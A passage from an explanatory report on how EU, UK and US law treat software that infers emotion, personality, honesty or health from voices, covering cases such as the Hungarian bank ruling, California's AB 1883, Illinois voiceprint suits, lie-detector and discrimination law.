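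The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it also said that interests must be weighed separately for employees because of their subordinate position. The Forum sees the same reasoning behind the later ban. The authority treated the results as ordinary personal data, not as biometric data in the GDPR's narrow sense, so it ruled against the bank without applying the stricter rules for biometric data.

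The decision doesn't make analysing customers' emotions unlawful everywhere in the EU. A regulator in another country might accept it if a different bank told callers plainly, let them opt out and kept the scores only briefly. The accuracy of the software played little part in the published reasoning, so the case is more useful as evidence about secrecy and poor safeguards than about whether emotion scores are good enough to use.

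### Consent and the awareness survey

Under the GDPR, consent has to be informed, specific and freely given. European regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because someone who fears for his job can't easily refuse. If the parcel company asked the agent to agree to voice scoring and he signed, it would mainly be because he wanted to keep working there.

Callers have more freedom but little information. In June 2020 Kröger and colleagues showed 683 UK residents a video of less than two minutes about what software can infer from a voice, then asked how aware of this they had been beforehand. Of these residents, 48.2% had been at least somewhat aware that software can infer age and gender, compared with 18.7% for physical and mental health. Technical experience helped surprisingly little, as about half of the 120 people with a lot of experience in computer science had on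 average been unaware or only slightly aware.

Because the questions came after the video, some people may have claimed knowledge they didn't have, which would make true awareness lower. Six years of news about AI may have raised it since. If the 18.7% still holds, then of 1,000 callers who press a key to accept recording "for quality purposes", about 813 would have little or no idea that the recording could reveal an illness, so they can't have meaningfully agreed to that use of it.

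A better notice could fix part of this. The survey suggests that it would also change what people choose, since respondents became less willing to use voice assistants after watching the video. Of the respondents, 40.7% were quite or very worried about such inferences, and 38.7% were slightly worried or not worried at all. A company that asked clearly would probably get many refusals and many acceptances, and it would need another way to serve the people who refused.

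Even a good notice can't list inferences that become possible only later. Kröger and colleagues use their findings to challenge the idea of informed consent. Their evidence is strong against the vague consent that companies usually collect, but weaker against consent to one clearly described use.

### Britain

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR as the "UK GDPR" but didn't adopt the AI Act. A British employer may therefore analyse the emotion in its agents' voices if it can justify this under data protection law. These rules apply to the British call centres where, according to union representatives, sentiment scores can affect pay. A British vendor that sells in the EU, or whose scores are used there, still has to follow the AI Act.

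In October 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations against relying on emotion analysis technologies. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said that they "may not work yet, or indeed ever", and that the ICO had yet to see one that satisfied data protection law. The warning did not ban the technologies, and the ICO doesn't appear to have fined anyone for analysing emotions in voices.

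In a related case in February 2024, the ICO ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The ICO found that staff had no clear way to opt out and, because of the imbalance of power, were unlikely to feel able to refuse. An employer that scores voices would face the same objection and would find it harder to show that its method works, because a fingerprint can be checked against a known person.

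Under ICO guidance, the stricter rules apply if a company sets out to infer someone's health or treats the person differently because of the inference, however uncertain the guess is. For example, an insurer using a depression detector would have to follow these rules even if the detector were often wrong.

British law has moved away from the EU's on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make important decisions without human involvement in more cases, as long as they inform the people affected and let them challenge the result and ask for human review. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data. An agent who loses a bonus because of an automated score could contest the decision, but he would first have to suspect that the score was wrong.

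The Equality Act 2010 may give some workers a stronger claim. If software marks down an agent whose disability makes her voice hoarse or flat, she could argue that her employer discriminated against her or failed to make a reasonable adjustment. She must prove that the software's use put her at a disadvantage her employer can't justify, but she doesn't have to prove how it infers emotion. She would still need evidence of how other disabled agents scored, and an agent whose voice is naturally cold but who has no disability couldn't make this claim.

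### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed a more general solution in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that data protection law focuses on the data a company collects and treats what it infers as "economy class" personal data, with weaker rights. Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, which are those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify three things:

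1. why this kind of data is an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an inference as unreasonable. If the agent challenged his empathy score, his employer would have to show that the method measures empathy at all, so he wouldn't have to prove how empathetic he really was on Tuesday.

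Software that predicts conscientiousness from an interview would be hard to defend on the third question, because its scores barely match applicants' ratings of themselves. But it predicts raters' impressions much better, so a vendor could say it measures "perceived conscientiousness" and claim that it is fairly reliable. The second question would then matter more, because the employer would have to explain why strangers' impressions of a voice are relevant to packing parcels or answering complaints.

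The test protects people better against being misjudged than against having private facts revealed. A program that detected depression correctly 95% of the time would easily satisfy the third question. Only the first two could stop an insurer from using it, and they depend on what a court finds acceptable, not on statistics. Companies would object to revealing their methods, and small ones might find the required testing expensive. Neither the EU nor the UK has adopted the proposal in full, though the AI Act's duties on accuracy and documentation bring EU law somewhat closer to it.

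### Bans or case-by-case rules

Supporters of a ban point to weak science and employees' inability to refuse, problems that better paperwork can't solve. The EU's data protection bodies went further than the Act does, calling AI that infers emotions "highly undesirable" and asking for a general prohibition with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. A ban also takes less work to enforce. The Hungarian authority had to examine one bank's notices, risk assessment and balancing of interests, and its decision bound only that bank.

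Case-by-case rules can separate useful systems from harmful ones. Counting angry callers each month to check on a courier is far easier to defend than using the same program to dock one agent's pay. Such rules can also adapt as the technology improves. Critics already consider the AI Act too burdensome. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), for example, Vera Lúcia Raposo objects to "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real".

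If accuracy rises, the argument that the science is weak will become less persuasive, but the argument about employers' power over staff will not. An employer with perfect software would know every day which agents were unhappy, and the agents would have no way to hide it. That makes a ban easier to justify for staff than for customers, who can sometimes switch to another company.

The main weakness of the EU's ban is that it depends on which data the inference is drawn from. Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, forbids gig-work platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process any personal data on workers' emotional or psychological state, whether it comes from a voice, a transcript or typed messages. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Couriers who work through an app could therefore have more protection than customer service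 agents.

Extending that rule to all employees would close the transcript gap, but it would also create a new dispute over where measuring words ends and describing emotion begins. Many call-scoring products count how often an agent says "sorry" and, on the same screen, report the agent as "unfriendly", which is close to describing an emotion.

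## What does United States law allow?

The United States has no national ban on inferring emotion from a voice, but from 1 January 2027 California will forbid employers to use AI to infer their employees' emotions. Unlike the EU's ban, California's seems to cover transcripts as well as sound. Job applicants and customers depend for protection mainly on laws about biometric data, lie detectors, wiretapping and discrimination, most of which are older than today's emotion software.

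### California's AB 1883

California's Assembly Bill 1883 bars employers from using a "workplace surveillance tool" with AI on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state", or for collecting data from their nervous systems (final text in CalMatters' bill tracker, *AB 1883*, 2026). A surveillance tool is any system that collects employees' communications, biometrics, behaviour or other data, unless a person does the observing directly. The law also applies to public employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, along with three other laws on AI and surveillance at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

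The final text doesn't limit the ban to biometric data. The bill originally defined emotion recognition as the analysis of physical signs such as "vocal intonation", but legislators dropped that definition in April. *AB 1883* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes the change as a move towards technology-neutral language. A program that analysed only a transcript would therefore apparently break the law if it labelled the parcel agent "irritated", but probably not if it just counted his apologies.

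Other amendments weakened the bill:

| | Earlier versions | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Software banned | Any tool "capable of" inferring emotion | A tool the employer uses to infer emotion |
| Other banned inferences | Disability, religion, union activity and others | None |
| Lawsuits by workers | Allowed | Removed |
| Enforcement by the Labor Commissioner | Required | Optional |

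The change to the second row matters because many call-scoring products include emotion features. An employer may now keep such a product if it doesn't use those features, and an investigator would have to prove that the employer had used them.

The law doesn't protect job applicants, because an "employee" is someone who already works for the employer. Inferring an employee's extraversion would probably be lawful, since the law doesn't mention personality and extraversion is not an emotional state. Scoring only the caller's anger would probably be lawful too. But if a manager ranked agents by how angry their callers were, a prosecutor could argue that the company was using the tool on employees to infer "an individual's" emotions. The EU's ban doesn't seem to cover such a ranking.

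One exemption covers aircraft development and defence or space work where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with federal law or a federal contract. The law also says it doesn't prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety". An earlier version allowed safety tools only if they did not infer emotion, but legislators later deleted that condition. An employer could therefore argue that it may monitor its drivers' voices for anger. Barnes & Thornburg (2026), a law firm, reads the safety provision more narrowly, as allowing safety tools only if they fall outside the ban.

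The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a court can order an employer to stop. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. For a call centre with 300 agents who each take 700 calls a month, the maximum would be $150,000 if each agent counts as one violation, or $105 million a month if each call does. Employees might also try to use California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue on the state's behalf over many labour law breaches.

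Unions argued that emotion software can misread cultural differences and label ordinary speech "aggressive". They cited call centres at MetLife and Humana, where supervisors received reports of which agents the software had prompted most often. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, added that the bill would protect workers at public bodies and small companies, which California's general privacy law doesn't cover.

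Business groups wanted to keep tools that detect shouting or calls for help, and tools that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. The final wording leaves room for the first kind, because a microphone can detect loud speech without inferring anger. Local governments feared that the bill would cover ordinary cameras and key fobs, but the amendments removed most of the provisions that worried them. A broader predecessor, AB 1221, had stalled in committee in the California Legislature.

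Newsom also signed Senate Bill 947, which bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone solely because of an automated decision. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that an employer that relies primarily on software must have a person corroborate the result, then notify the employee. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. It may not help an agent who loses a bonus because of a low empathy score, unless the loss counts as discipline.

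### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act protects customers and applicants as well as employees, but only against the collection of data that could identify them. A company must get informed written consent before it collects a voiceprint, and must publish a policy for destroying it (Porter, 2026, *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc*). People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits damages to one violation per person, according to Dorsey's *BIPA Financial Institution Exemption*.

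The Act names voiceprints without defining them. In a 2022 ruling about an AI system that took drive-through orders, the judge wrote that pitch, volume or accent alone is not a voiceprint, because none of them can single out one person (FindLaw, *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation*). He let the claim proceed because the customer alleged that McDonald's used the system to recognise repeat visitors. Jones Day, the company's law firm, reports in *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023) that McDonald's later argued that its software recognised speech but did not identify speakers, and that the two sides agreed to drop the case.

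On that reasoning, a score such as "angry, 58%" is not a voiceprint. The lists of numbers that a neural network computes to reach that score are a harder case, because speaker recognition programs use similar lists.

Courts disagree about how much the ability to identify someone matters. Ferrero (2025) describes *Zellmer v. Meta*, in which a federal appeals court dismissed a claim over a face scan because Meta could not use the scan to identify the person. In *Delgado v. Meta* (2026), a judge refused to end a case about audio from Facebook and Messenger. She wrote that it did not matter whether Meta had identified the speaker, because "BIPA applies if it could." Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* warns that linking recordings to employee or customer accounts could therefore create a legal risk. MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026)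 reports that Meta asked in June for permission to appeal immediately, so the point is unsettled.

Software that separates one speaker from another may also create a voiceprint. In a *Class Action Complaint* (2025), Katelin Cruz alleges that the meeting transcriber Fireflies captured her voiceprint when it worked out which remarks were hers. Many call-scoring products must also work out whether the agent or the caller is speaking, unless the phone system records them separately. The allegation hasn't been proved, but it shows how a company could face a voiceprint claim even if it never uses its software to identify anyone.

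A court has allowed 1.2 million Alexa users to sue Amazon together over Voice ID, a feature that learns to recognise a user's voice (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128*, 2025). At $1,000 per user, damages would total $1.2 billion.

Six job applicants sued HireVue under the Act, alleging that its video interviews assessed their personality and emotional intelligence. In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2024), however, the claim the judge allowed concerned the geometry of their faces. He also held that Illinois's separate law on AI video interviews doesn't replace the Act. A later version of the complaint covered voices too, but the remaining applicants dropped the suit in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). The suit therefore ended without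 a ruling on whether scoring an applicant's voice requires consent under the Act.

The Act also has geographical limits. In *McGoveran*, Illinois residents phoned the financial company John Hancock about their retirement accounts. Amazon's servers in Virginia handled the calls, and Pindrop, a company in Georgia, checked the callers' voiceprints. In May 2026 the appeals court ruled against the callers. It held that Pindrop was exempt as a financial institution, because checking the identity of people making transactions is closely related to banking, and that Amazon's conduct did not take place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. A caller in Chicago may therefore have no claim if a company analyses her voice outside Illinois.

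### Lie-detector laws

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking employees or applicants to take a lie-detector test, or from using the results of one. Its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and any similar device used to give an opinion about a person's honesty, so a product labelled "risk assessment" may still fall under the law.

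The Act has exceptions for investigating thefts and for hiring some security guards and people who handle drugs. These exceptions allow only a polygraph, which records breathing, heart activity and skin response, so a private employer that may give a guard a polygraph test still can't score the guard's voice for deception. Government employers are exempt from the Act, and so are federal agencies testing certain defence and intelligence contractors.

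Mood and personality scores fall outside the Act unless the employer uses them to judge honesty. In *Baker v. CVS Health* (2024), an applicant sued under Massachusetts's own lie-detector law, alleging that CVS had used a HireVue interview to assess his integrity and honour. The judge let the claim proceed without deciding whether the software was a lie detector. Applicants could bring the same challenge over personality software if its vendor advertises that it finds honest workers.

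California Penal Code section 637.3 also protects customers. It forbids anyone from examining a person's "voice prints or other voice stress patterns" to determine whether that person's statements are true, unless the person has given express written consent in advance. Police officers are exempt. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater.

In recent years callers have sued companies under this section for using voice to check identity in their call centres. They argue that when a caller gives her name and software compares her voice with a stored voiceprint, the software is testing whether her statement is true. That fits the wording of the section, although the mention of stress patterns suggests that legislators were thinking of lie detectors. Software that only labels a caller "angry" probably falls outside the section, because it does not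 judge whether she is telling the truth. An insurer that scores claimants' answers for signs of deception comes much closer to violating the section.

### Wiretap claims and customer data

Federal wiretap law generally allows a company to record a call if one party agrees, and the company can be that party. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. It also forbids outsiders from learning what people say on a call without everyone's consent, and a caller can claim $5,000 per violation.

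This creates a problem for companies that use outside software. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned businesses such as Hulu and Verizon objected that Google had listened in through its call-centre software. Google argued that it was merely a tool of those businesses. The judge let the claim proceed because Google was allegedly able to use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. Other judges have asked whether the vendor actually used the data for itself, which is harder for a caller to find out.

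These claims concern who is listening rather than what they infer, so wiretap law gives the caller little help if the parcel company announces the recording and analyses her mood on its own computers. In 2026 California's legislature passed a bill to curb some private wiretap suits, which could limit these claims further.

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives customers and employees of larger companies a right to see and delete their personal information. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to see this information covers inferences a company has drawn about someone. A caller could therefore ask a company for the anger score it gave her, but she would have to suspect that the score exists. The right to see the score doesn't require the company to show that it is accurate.

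### Biased scores at work

Discrimination law applies whether software analyzes sound or text. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employment test must measure the skill it claims to measure, not an applicant's impaired speech, unless it is a test of speaking. An employer that rejected a hoarse applicant for low agreeableness would struggle to meet that standard. The Act also forbids medical examinations before a job offer, so screening applicants' voices for depression could be unlawful even if the results were accurate.

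The Civil Rights Act of 1964 can cover scores that disadvantage people because of race, sex or national origin, which often affects accent. Federal guidelines compare the rates at which two groups pass a test:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{pass rate of the less successful group}}{\text{pass rate of the more successful group}}$$

If a voice assessment passes 60% of native English speakers and 45% of applicants born in Korea, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a harmful effect. The employer must then show that the assessment is related to the job and necessary for the business, which would be hard without evidence that the scores predict performance. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

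California's rules, in force since October 2025, warn that software analysing an applicant's tone of voice may discriminate. Employers remain liable when a vendor runs the software and must keep the relevant records for four years, according to K&L Gates' *California Employment Law Update for 2026*. The records matter because a rejected applicant can't see how the software scored other applicants.

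A complaint from March 2025 shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. The American Civil Liberties Union represented a deaf Indigenous woman who had a HireVue interview for a promotion at Intuit, a software company. She said she received feedback advising her to practise "active listening". Both companies denied discriminating, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI assessment for the interview.

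### Insurance and credit

No federal law specifically bans insurers or lenders from using emotion or personality inferred from a voice. State insurance laws generally forbid unfair discrimination, meaning different prices for people with the same expected costs. Those laws wouldn't stop a life insurer from using a voice test that accurately predicted early death. Federal law does stop most health insurers from charging sick people more. Colorado's rules on outside data go further than those of most states.

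State laws generally require insurers to investigate a claim reasonably before refusing to pay it. A high-risk voice rating is weak grounds for refusal, since most of the claimants it flags may be honest. But these laws don't clearly forbid insurers from using the rating to decide whom to investigate. Regulators, rather than claimants, usually enforce the laws, so a claimant whose payment is delayed may be unable to sue.

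The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. If a bank refused a loan because 30 seconds of speech suggested low conscientiousness, it couldn't truthfully cite only the applicant's income. The Act also bars discrimination based on race, sex, national origin and several other characteristics, but not disability.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a right to dispute errors in reports that outside agencies sell for decisions on credit, insurance or jobs. It covers information about a person's character as well as their debts. A vendor that sold lenders a personality score based on its own collection of recordings could fall under the Act. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a vendor that only analyses recordings supplied by the lender.

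### Other states and Congress

Texas law also restricts the collection of voiceprints. Meta settled with the state under that law for $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026). Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the law, so a Texan caller can't bring the kind of private suit that is common in Illinois.

Illinois has added two narrower rules. Since January 2026, employers there must tell applicants and employees when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and discipline, and may not use it in a way that discriminates. A 2025 law on therapy bars licensed professionals from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. Therapists therefore face a stricter rule than call centres, although they have a more obvious reason to want this information.

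Congress could override state AI laws but had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A successful challenge could stop California from enforcing AB 1883, though the order itself can't repeal it.

### Four people in California

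Suppose four people in California speak to private companies in January 2027, and the same program scores each of them for emotion, personality and honesty. They are a job applicant, an employee, someone calling about a late parcel and someone making an insurance claim for a burglary.

| Person | Emotion | Personality | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Allowed, subject to discrimination law | Allowed, subject to discrimination law | Banned, with no exception for voice analysis in private hiring |
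| Employee | Banned, with a disputed exception for safety | Allowed, subject to discrimination law | Banned |
| Caller | Allowed if the recording is lawful | Allowed if the recording is lawful | Only with written consent in advance |
| Insurance claimant | Allowed if the recording is lawful, subject to insurance law | Allowed if the recording is lawful, subject to insurance law | Only with written consent in advance |

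In Illinois, the employer could score the employee's emotions. But all four people might have a claim if the program created their voiceprints without written consent and enough of the work took place in the state.

A stricter ban doesn't always give people a right to sue. If the insurer tests the claimant's honesty after she merely says "yes" to a recorded message, she can sue for at least $1,000 because she hasn't consented in writing. The employee whose boss unlawfully scores his emotions can't sue directly under AB 1883, but he can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who may decide not to act.
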